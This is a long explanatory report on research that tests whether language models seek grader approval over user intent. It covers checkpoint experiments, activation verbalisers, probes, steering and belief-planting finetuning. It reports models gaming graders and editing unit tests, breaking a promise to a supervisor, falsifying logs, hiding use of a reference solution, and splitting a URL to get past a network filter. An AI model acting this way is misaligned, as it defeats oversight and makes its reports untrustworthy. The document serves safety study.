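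The count misses cases where a model recognises the test without writing that down. Even so, it makes it less likely that the late o3 checkpoint failed to show larger gaps than the early one because it often recognised the test and deliberately chose the other side. Researchers rarely saw it do this. The explanation based on metagaming therefore has to rely mostly on long, wavering reasoning with no clear connection to the answer. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that this reasoning causes the smaller gaps.

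The critical essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* objects to treating such reasoning as a departure from the task. It argues that a model has to work out how the text it receives came about, including who wrote the test, so it is sensible for the model to wonder why a request for a number mentions a grader. Schoen accepts that the concept of metagaming is loose, but replies that models also reason about monitors and rewards that their tasks never mention. The objection is strongest for the tests in this section because their prompts mention the grader. Reasoning about the grader is then weak evidence of score-seeking unless the model also gives up what the user wants to satisfy the grader.

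### Would a schemer give itself away?

The late o3 checkpoint often gave up what the user wanted in the odd-or-even test, and commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* dispute what this reveals. The commenter who credits safety training with a real improvement also argues that the late checkpoint must be close to a plain score-seeker, interested only in its score on the current episode. A schemer with a longer-term goal would be unlikely to take such obvious bait, because doing so would show its developers a problem that they have fairly easy ways to reduce. One is inoculation prompting, which means explicitly asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. The commenter therefore sees the task as something like an honest test, in which the model revealed its misalignment because it cared more about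 the immediate reward.

Schoen's answer is that "we can't tell what it is". The model's reasoning fits several motives. Sometimes it concludes that nobody will catch it, sometimes that the developers really want it to follow the hint, and sometimes it reaches no clear conclusion. In other tests, it often chose misaligned actions because it reasoned that the developer wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. When told in the prompt that there would be a human review, the model often decided that the review was a bluff. A model that doesn't expect anyone to look isn't knowingly risking exposure to get the reward.

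Schoen also disputes the assumption about how a schemer would behave. The model had so far been through only capabilities training, which put little pressure on it to appear aligned, so it had no particular reason to avoid exposure. A model with a long-term goal could have learned a simple habit of going for the reward, because that had worked so often, without reasoning from that goal each time. It could also reason, probably correctly, that a strange number in a toy task wouldn't lead developers to carry out an expensive retraining. Schoen does not believe that this particular checkpoint was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, since it wasn't capable enough at long tasks, but he argues that the test can't rule this out.

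The commenter was not fully persuaded. They replied that even if the reasoning is messy, following this kind of hint would be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer.

How much the result favours a plain score-seeker over a schemer depends on how cautious the schemer would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain score-seeker follows the hint 80% of the time. If a schemer would follow it only 5% of the time, seeing the model follow it once multiplies the odds in favour of a plain score-seeker by 16. If a schemer would follow it 60% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.3. The commenter is thinking of a careful schemer that takes the threat of exposure seriously, while Schoen is thinking of one that has learned to rely on habit or sees little risk. The result is good evidence against the first kind and very weak evidence against the second.

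The comparison with an honest test also fails, because in an honest test the model has real control over the reward. In the odd-or-even test, the metadata and the announced reviews are only text that the researchers put in the prompt, and the model sometimes suspected this. Its answer therefore shows what it did while unsure about the rules, which may differ from what it would do if it believed them.

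A third possibility, which neither side of this exchange discusses much, is that the model is acting on a reflex instilled by training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes such reflexes, which persist when they no longer serve any purpose, from flexible pursuit of reward. The essay is mainly about coding agents in everyday use, and its author accepts that models do adapt to what they think a grader wants. Some of the odd-or-even results count against a simple reflex, since the late checkpoint distinguished "reward" from "cost" and decoded a hint in a language it would rarely have needed. Its persistence after clear instructions to stop looks more like a reflex but doesn't prove one, because the prompt still indicated a reward for odd numbers, which would have given a flexible score-seeker a reason to continue too.

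The results are stronger evidence that the late checkpoint was a score-seeker on this task than of why it was one. To separate a schemer from a plain score-seeker, testers would need the model to believe that a review will happen and that a bad result will lead to retraining. A schemer that wants to avoid retraining should then stop following the hint, while a plain score-seeker should stop only if it expects the review to lower its current score. The prompt would therefore also have to make clear that the score is already final.

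## Internal tests for score-seeking

Tests that state the grader's preference in the prompt depend on how the model interprets the prompt and chooses to respond. Internal tests instead read or change the model's activations. A model that recognises a test can easily change its answer, but it probably has much less control over its activations. However, activity related to grading has several possible explanations, and most do not require the model to value its score.

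### From representation to motive

An internal test for score-seeking has to show that the model represents a grader, that this representation affects what the model does, and that it has this effect because the model wants the grader's approval.

A model can know that it is being evaluated and not act on it, or act on it for reasons other than the score. The same is true of programmers who know that a colleague will review their code. One ignores the review and writes as usual. A second adds comments because the reviewer will need them to follow the code, and a third adds the same comments because this reviewer gives high marks for them. The second and third would both write fewer comments if they forgot about the review. We could tell their motives apart only if the reviewer liked something that was bad for the program.

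| Model | Represents a grader | Behaves differently if the representation is weakened | Follows the grader against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects grading but ignores it | Yes | No | No |
| Explains its work more fully when someone will check it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seeks a high score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the published internal evidence shows only that models represent graders. Some steering experiments also show influence.

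### Turning activations into words

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had already searched the training transcripts of its Claude Mythos Preview for awareness of a grader that the model didn't put in writing. For later models, it relied mainly on natural language autoencoders. A natural language autoencoder compresses a model's activations at one token into a short text description, then tries to rebuild the activations from that text. The component that writes the description is called the activation verbaliser.

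One of these descriptions comes from a test in which Claude Mythos 5 was not allowed to access the internet directly. A filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, and it then split the address into fragments that the filter would miss. At those tokens, the verbaliser produced "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". A reader can check this description against the command, which did contain a split address, but a description of what a model thinks about its grader is much harder to check.

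Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance, but the verbaliser can produce false descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 warns that a description alone shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. If the verbaliser describes a model as trying to please a grader, that is therefore evidence that the model represents the idea of pleasing a grader, but not that this idea affects its behaviour or that it wants to please the grader.

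### The 5% figure for Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a preliminary search for grader awareness in tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning. The researchers took activations at 50 random tokens that the model had written in each episode and used the verbaliser to describe each activation. A classifier based on Claude then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader or a scoring rubric.

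This is the source of the 5% figure mentioned earlier, which is the share of episodes with signs of grader awareness that was neither prompted nor written down. The signs appeared on ordinary code, unrelated reasoning and text meant for the user. A second classifier looked for "exploitative" awareness, meaning the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to game the grader instead of meeting the intended objective. It found this in 0.5% of all episodes. That figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, so it doesn't follow that a tenth of the unprompted, unwritten cases were exploitative.

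The 5% could be too low or too high. Suppose one description of a grader is enough to flag an episode. If a model represents its grader at 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them in about 60% of episodes (0.99⁵⁰). But if the verbaliser and classifier together falsely detect a grader at one token in a thousand, they will flag about 5% of episodes (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) even if the model never represents a grader.

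Based on other early experiments, Anthropic has some confidence that the verbaliser did not simply invent the awareness, but it does not trust the method to give precise rates. It thinks the true rate could be higher than the measured one because it sampled so few tokens. The measured rate is also an average over training, so it may not describe the finished model.

Using one Claude model to judge another adds further uncertainty. The critical review *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For example, if Claude models tend to mistake ordinary talk of code quality for talk of a grader, a second Claude model may repeat the mistake. Having people label a random sample of the descriptions would help measure this error.

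### More detailed evidence from Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same parameters, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic studied grader awareness in another version of this model and warns that the differences could significantly affect the results.

The researchers divided training environments for coding by the risk that a model could earn reward by exploiting a model-based grader. They again sampled 50 tokens per episode, but this time Claude read a summary of the environment and the transcript before deciding whether the episode showed unwritten awareness. Passive awareness, in which the model only seems to note that a grader exists, was considerably more common in the high-risk environments. So was exploitative awareness, which appeared almost nowhere else.

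In one transcript, the project's version history contained the finished reference solution, and the task did not forbid the model from looking at it. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the task was graded and chose to use the reference, but justified this as ordinary engineering. The verbaliser described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. The model's final report did not mention the reference. This is closer to evidence of motive than most of the examples, but the damaging part of the interpretation still depends on the verbaliser. The probe that flagged the transcript was meant to detect boredom, so a probe's label can be a poor guide to what it finds.

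To check the verbaliser, Anthropic built probes from contrasting sentences. The plain sentence was "The Assistant is writing code:". Its partners described the assistant as writing code in a training episode, being graded on correctness or style, or exploiting a model judge. For each sampled activation a, the researchers subtracted the average activation μ and measured how closely the result pointed in the probe's direction v:

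cos θ = (a − μ) · v / (‖a − μ‖ ‖v‖)

A value near 1 means the two directions are nearly the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Scores were broadly higher in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, they were also higher on transcripts where the verbaliser had found grader awareness. The two methods therefore partly agree, but they use the same activations, so a misleading feature in them could affect both methods.

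An attempt to confirm the result with sparse autoencoders failed. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation as a sum of learned directions:

a ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ is its strength. For any one activation, most strengths are zero, so researchers can try to name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. Anthropic could not measure grader awareness this way, and suggests that the autoencoders may have lacked suitable directions or that its procedure for interpreting them was inadequate. Grader awareness combines several simpler ideas, such as training, judgement and a standard to meet, and may not have its own direction.

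Grader awareness also increased over training in the high-risk environments, with passive awareness growing more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that read only the chain of thought looked for references to guidelines or instructions that were not in the task, which could be a sign that the model was imagining a rubric. It also detected an increase, but flagged far fewer episodes than the verbaliser.

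Models that are more aware of a grader do not necessarily cheat more. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that written grader awareness in training was similar to that of Claude Opus 5 on matched coding tasks, and was higher in agentic coding environments than in alignment environments. Yet Mythos 5.1 had a rate of successful cheating in training environments at or near the lowest of any recent model. These findings cover only written awareness, so they do not update the 5% figure for unwritten awareness in Opus 4.8.

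### Steering against the grader

To test whether the earlier version of Mythos 5 was influenced by its representation of a grader, Anthropic steered the model away from that representation. The researchers used three of the directions that contrasted plain coding with coding for a grader or exploiting a model judge. They weakened each direction at every layer, but slightly enough that output quality hardly suffered.

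They had chosen three habits that they believed graders encouraged:

- presenting minor decisions as "judgment calls"
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

All three became less common in the text meant for users, and the model earned less reward for its behaviour in the same environments. The reward fell most when the researchers used the direction most specific to exploiting a judge. This is some evidence that the effect depended on the content of the directions, since there is no obvious reason a general disturbance would produce this pattern.

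This is good evidence of influence, but the effects were modest. Anthropic reports that steering mainly changed how the model presented its work, not the content of its solutions, although the researchers measured only effects on the three habits and the reward. They saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. They did not try steering the model towards grader awareness, which could have shown whether such awareness led to more exploitation.

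The experiment used only one unrelated contrast as a control, a pair of sentences about a train arriving at or leaving a station. The GLM-5 results suggest that one is not enough. In separate experiments, Anthropic steered Mythos 5 against evaluation awareness and used five such controls. Some controls increased misaligned behaviour about as much as the most effective of the three evaluation-related directions, although only that direction also clearly reduced written awareness. The corresponding experiments on Opus 4.8 used steering ten times as strong, which measurably degraded the output and made the results harder to interpret.

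The model's behaviour in deployment could be different if these habits depend on a grader. Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of its staff's real use of the model. This is also a partial check on the verbaliser, since a method that produced false signs of grader awareness everywhere should have produced them in those transcripts too.

The researchers then tried to make training prompts look more like deployment by rewriting the user's messages and adding parts of the software that surrounds the deployed model. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness decreased only modestly. Such a small decrease would be unlikely to change the habits much if awareness alone controlled them, so other features of the training prompts must also matter, as Anthropic concludes.

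Even when steering changes a model's behaviour, the change doesn't reveal the motive. A score-seeker might flag a decision as a judgment call because the judge rewards this, while an intent-aligned model might do it because someone checking the work would want to know. A third model might do it only out of a habit tied to settings that resemble training. All three would stop when steering weakened their sense of being graded.

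Steering may remove only what prompts Mythos 5 to seek a high score, so the lower reward doesn't show that the model became less inclined to seek one.

### How recognising a test contaminates the readings

The contrasting sentences used to find a grader direction differ in more than whether they mention grading. A sentence that says the code will be graded on its style also places the assistant in a training episode, which is an artificial setting. A direction found by comparing that sentence with one about plain coding may therefore represent both the grader and the artificial setting.

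Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation has only two numbers, the first for grading and the second for how test-like the situation is. Plain coding gives (0, 0), and graded coding in a training episode gives (2, 3). The "grader" probe uses the difference between them, the direction (2, 3), which has length √13. A real job whose output an automatic checker will grade might give (2, 0), which scores 4/√13, or 1.1, on this probe. An obvious test that nobody will grade might give (0, 4), which scores 12/√13, or 3.3. The ungraded test would therefore score three times as high on the probe as the graded job.

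Testers can separate the two properties by varying them independently, as Devbunova did with format and purpose. They would need descriptions of a graded test, an ungraded test, a graded real job and an ungraded real job. They would then subtract ungraded from graded within each setting and average the two differences. In the example, this gives (2, 0), so the ungraded test scores 0. Anthropic's sentences already allow part of this comparison, because one mentions a training episode but not grading. Subtracting it from a sentence that mentions both would remove much of what the two sentences share.

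Measures of evaluation awareness may also pick up grader awareness. Anthropic measures evaluation awareness by averaging the scores of three probes. One of them, Monitoring Sensitivity, comes from contrasting prompts in which someone monitors or reviews the output with prompts in which nobody does. If a monitor counts as a grader, this probe measures grader awareness at least as directly as it measures recognition of a test. Another probe, Testing vs. Conversation, may also reflect how friendly and conversational the model is.

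The available measures of whether a model recognises a test often disagree, so testers who leave out episodes with high recognition may leave out different episodes depending on the measure they use. Across Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5, the probes, the verbaliser and the model's own estimate of whether a transcript was a test had only small positive correlations with one another. On audits built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores comparable to those for real use, while the other two measures gave markedly higher scores.

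All the measures were higher in scenarios that another Claude model rated as more suspicious. This suggests that they track something real, but it is a problem for tests of motive. A conflict between grader and user can itself look suspicious, so activity related to tests and graders could rise whether or not the model cares about its score.

Even a clear reading can leave the reason for a model's behaviour uncertain. In one case, researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer for Mythos 5, and the model continued it briefly before refusing to go on. The model wrote nothing about a test, but the verbaliser's output repeatedly described the situation as a test of whether it would comply. Anthropic could not determine whether this suspicion contributed to the refusal. If it did, the model might have wanted to pass, or it might have taken the suspicious request as another sign that the answer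 was harmful.

The false negative from the geography quiz can occur here too. A score-seeker's activations could represent a grader and a correct guess that the grader rewards honesty, while the model's answer and its reasons for that answer look entirely cooperative.

### An audit with a known answer

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true motive, so it is hard to say whether an internal test has found it. Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a model organism to do whatever it believed would be favoured by reward models, which are graders that predict what people would approve of.

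They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models gave higher ratings to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

The model also exploited the five biases that the researchers had held back, which it had read about but never been rewarded for exploiting. This result is stronger evidence about motive than a description of the model's activations could be. A general tendency to do what reward models favour explains all 52 biases, whereas 47 separately learned habits would not explain these five.

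Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to draw out the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The result shows that auditors with access to a model's internals and training data can uncover an objective that the model hides. It is weaker evidence that activations alone can reveal a motive, because the successful teams could combine several kinds of evidence. Sparse autoencoders were also probably easier to use here than on Mythos 5. People interpret an autoencoder's directions by reading the texts that activate them, and this model's training data included many documents that openly discussed reward-model biases. If a model learns about its graders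 through ordinary reinforcement learning, there may be no such texts for auditors to find.

Finding a direction for reward-model biases also wouldn't show that the model cares about them. A model that had read the documents and had no interest in exploiting the biases could represent them just as clearly. To find out whether an internal test detects motive, researchers could run it on several versions of the same model:

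| Version | Training | What a good test of motive should report |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | Documents about the biases | Knowledge of graders, but no score-seeking |
| Habits only | The 47 behaviours, without the documents | Habits, but no score-seeking |
| Test recognition only | Practice at identifying tests | Recognition, but no score-seeking |
| Full organism | The documents and the training to exploit them | Score-seeking |

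A probe would be detecting knowledge if it gave the first and last versions the same score, and recognition if it gave a high score to the version trained to identify tests. Researchers would also have to check how the comparison models behave, because the documents alone might change their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues credit Marks and colleagues with showing that models given beliefs about what reward models score highly then behave accordingly.

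Developers can't make such clean comparisons for a finished commercial model, but they could still look for a pattern that test recognition alone would not produce. Suppose a model believes that its grader rewards the phrase "judgment call", and steering against the model's representation of the grader makes the phrase less common. The developers then make the model believe that the same grader penalises the phrase. If the model wants approval, it should now avoid the phrase when it represents the grader, and the same steering should make the phrase more common. A habit tied to test-like settings would give no reason to expect this reversal, and neither would test recognition if the prompts look equally test-like under both beliefs.

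The reversal would show that the grader's preference controls the behaviour. It would rule out belief transfer, in which an intent-aligned model assumes that the user agrees with the grader, only if the model also knew that the user wanted the opposite.

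## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

If a prompt states what the grader prefers, the model may disbelieve the statement or take it as a sign that it is in a test. Højmark and colleagues instead use contrastive synthetic document finetuning (contrastive SDF) to instill a belief about the grader's preference. They then give the model a coding task whose prompt doesn't mention what the grader likes.

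Odd beliefs are also easier to plant through training than through a prompt. If a model read in its prompt that OpenAI's leadership had a strict policy on loops in Python, it would probably think someone had made it up. Slocum and colleagues, whose finetuning recipe the researchers adapted, found that models treat facts learned from invented documents much like real knowledge, using them in related tasks and sticking to them under hostile questioning.

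### Writing two opposite worlds

The researchers chose three style decisions that come up often in Python and have no correct answer: whether to build a list with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or an explicit for-loop, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail at once. They also chose four parties that could have preferences: OpenAI's grader, the developers who use language models, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU regulation. The regulation is a control, because a coding model has little reason to care about it.

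To measure how a model chooses between the grader and users when it builds lists, they follow these steps:

1. Write a description of a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions, and another of a world in which users prefer for-loops. Write two more with the preferences reversed.
2. Have a language model extract the facts from each description and expand them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
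3. Combine the documents into two opposite sets. In one, the grader wants comprehensions and users want for-loops. In the other, the grader wants for-loops and users want comprehensions. Each set has about 20 million tokens.
4. Finetune one copy of the model on each set by having it predict the next token, as in its original training. Neither copy earns a reward for writing in either style.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

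One invented screencast script claims that solutions with consistent comprehensions pass 96% of code quality checks. A training manual from the invented EU world requires for-loops in certified aviation software. The researchers gave each party almost exactly the same amount of text, so that the model would not favor one party's preference just because it had read more about it.

The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI model acting on those preferences. In earlier work, Anthropic finetuned models on documents about a fictional Claude that is driven to maximise reward and prone to reward hacking. Using such documents here would confound the measurement, because a model that then followed the grader might only be imitating the fictional Claude.

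In early trials, models could answer direct questions about the planted facts but often ignored them when writing code. The researchers therefore removed two parts of the standard recipe, the tag at the start of each document and the ordinary web text mixed into the training data. Both make a model less likely to mention planted facts where they are irrelevant. Slocum and colleagues found that removing them also makes it slightly easier for the model to identify a belief as planted.

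### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose the documents said only that the grader rewards comprehensions, and the model began to write more of them. The model might value its score, or it might have inferred that users want comprehensions too, which is the belief transfer described earlier. Højmark and colleagues add that training on so many documents about comprehensions could simply make comprehensions more salient to the model.

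The opposite belief about users addresses both problems. Each copy reads about both styles, so extra attention to comprehensions should largely cancel out when the copies are compared. And if a model believes users prefer for-loops, it can't be writing comprehensions to please them.

This works only for the party named in the documents. Documents that set the grader's preference against EU law don't cover what users want, so a helpful model could still assume that users agree with the grader. The model also has to recall both preferences while it works. The o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned what users, the leadership or EU law preferred in their reasoning on coding tasks, and when they recalled the documents at all, they nearly always recalled the grader's preference. In one hand-picked transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader preferred single quotes but not that the leadership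 preferred double quotes, and it used single quotes.

A model in that position isn't knowingly choosing the grader over anyone. It could take the grader's preference as a sign of good code and follow it for the user's sake. The checkpoints could usually identify both parties' preferences when asked directly, but we can't tell whether that knowledge influenced them as they wrote. The contrastive design therefore reduces belief transfer but may not remove it.

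### The grader gap and saturation

The grader gap works as in the prompt-based tests, except that it compares two copies of the model instead of two prompts. For a feature f, such as using comprehensions, it is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

R is the share of answers that contain the feature, G is the grader and D is the opposing party. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero.

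This measure can saturate. A model that already uses double quotes 98% of the time has almost no room to use them more, however much it wants to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore usually report the gap in log-odds, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)):

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

A rise from 46% to 54% and a rise from 90% to 98% are both eight percentage points, but the first is a change of 0.32 in log-odds and the second is a change of 1.69. The second is larger in log-odds because it cuts the share of exceptions from 10% to 2%.

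Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the researchers estimate the rate for k successes in n attempts as (k + 1) / (n + 2). A feature that appears in 300 of 300 answers then has a rate of 99.7% and log-odds of 5.7. Near 0% or 100%, a few answers can still change the result a lot. For example, Kimi K2.5 almost never caught errors on one test, which made its average gap on that test very uncertain.

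### A promise to a supervisor

The clearest results come from tests that make a model choose between honesty and finishing a task. In Broken Promises Coding, a model needs a restricted file-editing tool to complete a Python assignment. To get the rights it needs, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then finish the assignment only by breaking the promise.

Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about similar situations, in which a constraint blocks a task and an agent can either secretly violate the constraint or admit failure. In one set, they wrote that the grader rewards finishing at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, they wrote that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership demands finishing at all costs. The table shows how often the early and late checkpoints from o3's capabilities training broke their promise,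 in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Compared with the opposite belief, the belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

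Finetuning the late checkpoint to believe that the grader rewards finishing barely changed how often it broke its promise, whereas finetuning it to believe that the grader rewards honesty made it keep it. The first belief may have had little effect because the checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished work, which it could reasonably have learned in training.

Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint much more honest, whichever party they said valued honesty. The researchers suspect that so much text about promises made honesty more salient. That effect could also have lowered the late checkpoint's rates, but it can't easily explain the gap between that checkpoint's two copies, because both sets of documents discussed honesty.

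The same finetuned models were also tested on Log Falsification, the test of faked records described earlier. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. This makes it less likely that the result depends on something peculiar to the promise task.

Belief transfer explains these results less easily than it explains a preference for quotation marks. In the promise task, the model has just made a promise to someone who doesn't want it to use the tool, so it can recognize the conflict without remembering an invented policy. However, the documents described situations much like the test, so a model could have learned what earns a reward in such situations without becoming sensitive to graders more broadly.

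### Coding style during o3's training

The coding-style experiment covered more of o3's training. Højmark and colleagues finetuned each of four checkpoints 36 times, once for every combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two opposite sets of documents. They ran the finetuned models on 14 coding evaluations. Ten involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor, but the researchers measured only the code's style. They included these ten because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about what is being graded.

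Averaged over all 14 evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three parties grew during training. The gaps among those three parties changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap in favour of the grader was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
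|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python Tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Broken Promises Coding | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Ethical-Dilemma Coding | 0.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Agentic Coding | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The trend was weak on Agentic Coding, where the model solves practice exercises with tools. On Ethical-Dilemma Coding, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. Of the 30 comparisons on the ten added tasks, 20 had a probability above 0.95. The researchers don't know why the results differ, but they suggest that some tasks may prompt less score-seeking or less recall of the documents.

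A probability of 1.00 here means that chance variation between answers is very unlikely to explain the rise. It doesn't account for differences between finetuning runs, because the researchers trained each version only once. As a partial check, they repeated one setting five times on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model, and the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. But these runs used an earlier recipe, and any two shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation could be greater.

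### Other explanations for the rise

The grader gap could have grown because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, not because they care more about graders. Højmark and colleagues point out that the gaps between the other parties stayed small and comparatively flat, so the models had not become more responsive to authorities in general. This only partly answers the objection, because a model with no preference between users and the leadership will have a gap near zero for that pair however well it absorbs the documents.

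The promise experiment gives a better reason to doubt this explanation. The documents changed the early checkpoint's behaviour a lot, so it had clearly learned something from them, but which side the grader took made little difference. All four checkpoints also answered accurately when asked directly what each party preferred, which is further evidence against the explanation.

The checkpoints did differ in how often they mentioned the facts during a task, which is separate from whether they knew them. On the ten added tasks, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned a planted preference rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Later checkpoints also attributed preferences to the right party more often. On one of these tasks, the share of mentions with the correct attribution rose from 63% to 94%.

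To control for this, the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one party's preference correctly and got none wrong. The average grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for every opponent. But the filter kept no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten added tasks, and none on several. The result is based on seven or eight evaluations and very few early answers. The filter also keeps answers that recall only the grader's preference, so it doesn't resolve the doubt about belief transfer.

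It is also debatable whether researchers should control for recall. A model that wants a high score has a reason to think about its grader, so recalling the grader's preferences more often may be part of score-seeking. For example, the researchers finetuned one of the models trained to please OpenAI's leadership on opposite preferences for the leadership and EU law. It then gave the leadership's preference correctly almost every time but EU law's only 27% of the time. In 18% of these answers, the model recalled both preferences and chose the leadership's to please it. When the researchers trained the same model on the EU documents alone, it recalled the law's preference perfectly.

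The researchers also tested several simpler explanations:

- **Longer reasoning.** Later checkpoints might have had more chances to remember the documents because they reasoned for longer. On the ten added tasks, the late checkpoint still had larger grader gaps than the early one when their reasoning was about the same length.
- **The scale.** Log-odds can exaggerate small changes near 0% and 100%. The rise also appeared in percentage points.
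- **Discarded answers.** Finetuning sometimes made models produce garbled text, which the main analysis left out. Including it made almost no difference.
- **Believability.** Later checkpoints might find it easier to believe that graders care about code style than that company leaders do. When asked to rate the documents for realism on a 20-point scale, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings than the early one for all four parties. The researchers call this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document may not show how much it learned from it.

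One partly untested explanation is that code style may be closer in meaning to graders than to users or executives, and a model might make that association more easily as it becomes a better programmer. The researchers suggest setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, but had not run this test. They cite the ten tasks with ethical conflicts as evidence against the explanation, but those tasks also measured code style. The promise and log results are better evidence because those tests measured honesty.

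### Models trained to please a known party

To check the method against known answers, Højmark and colleagues trained three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they told the model to favour that party in tasks with conflicting preferences and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then rewrote the model's reasoning to remove the instruction and present the preference as its own, and finetuned the model on the result.

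The method identified the right party for all three models on Short Python Tasks. For example, the grader-pleasing model's gap for comprehensions was 81 percentage points when it had to choose between the grader and users. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also favoured the right party on the other three evaluations. Results for the three style features were closely correlated in these models, although each correlation used only three pairs of parties.

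The user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users on those other three evaluations. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and OpenAI had trained it to rank some instructions above those of users. The user-pleasing model was also the least thoroughly trained of the three. It named users as its priority on 82% of direct questions, while the grader-pleasing model named the grader on 99%. In preliminary experiments, more varied training data moved the results towards users.

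These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the result. A tester who didn't know how the model had been trained would have concluded from three of the four evaluations that it mildly preferred the grader. The original model's lean towards the grader may be real, or the documents about graders may be more persuasive than those about users, which would bias every measurement in the same direction.

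Comparisons between related models are safer, because a constant bias in the documents would cancel out. On all four evaluations, the user-pleasing model's gap was further toward users than the original model's, as it should have been. For the same reason, the rise in the gap between o3 checkpoints is more trustworthy than its size at any one checkpoint, unless training also changed how strongly each kind of document influenced the model.

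The model organisms also show that the finetuning affects more than the intended beliefs. Before finetuning, they sided with their chosen party in 67 to 72% of test scenarios unrelated to code style. Afterwards, they did so in 37 to 46%, though they still chose that party about three times as often as either of the others. If contrastive SDF weakens an ordinary model's score-seeking in the same way, the method will underestimate that score-seeking.

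### Two independently trained reward hackers

Redwood Research provided two models for a harder test. It had trained them for its own purposes, one from gpt-oss-120b and the other from Kimi K2.5, and both had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the unit tests. Neither had been trained to please anyone called "the grader", so a larger gap would mean that their hacking had come with a broader interest in what graders reward.

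The gap grew in both models. The table shows the results for comprehensions on Short Python Tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Average grader gap, original | Average grader gap, reward hacker | Gap against users, original | Gap against users, reward hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 7 |

Before the measurement, Redwood had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had picked up reward hacking faster and reasoned about reward more openly. The much larger rise in its gap fits this impression, but Højmark and colleagues call the agreement only mild evidence. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than one trick. On the other three evaluations, the reward hackers' gaps were generally larger than the original models' gaps. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on Broken Promises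 Coding.

To check that the finetuning hadn't removed the hacking, the researchers gave the models a task with a test that no honest solution could pass. After finetuning, the gpt-oss-120b hacker still got past that test in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the original model. It mostly did so by writing code that gave a special answer for the impossible case, and rarely edited the test file.

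None of these models had a reason to hide its goals, so the results, like those of the prompt-based tests, don't show that the method would detect a model that was hiding them.

### How much of the confound remains

Contrastive SDF removes the most obvious clue in prompt-based tests, which is the stated conflict between a grader and someone else. Both copies of the model receive identical prompts, so they should recognise the test about equally often. If recognising a test makes a model write tidier code, for example, that effect should cancel out when the copies are compared.

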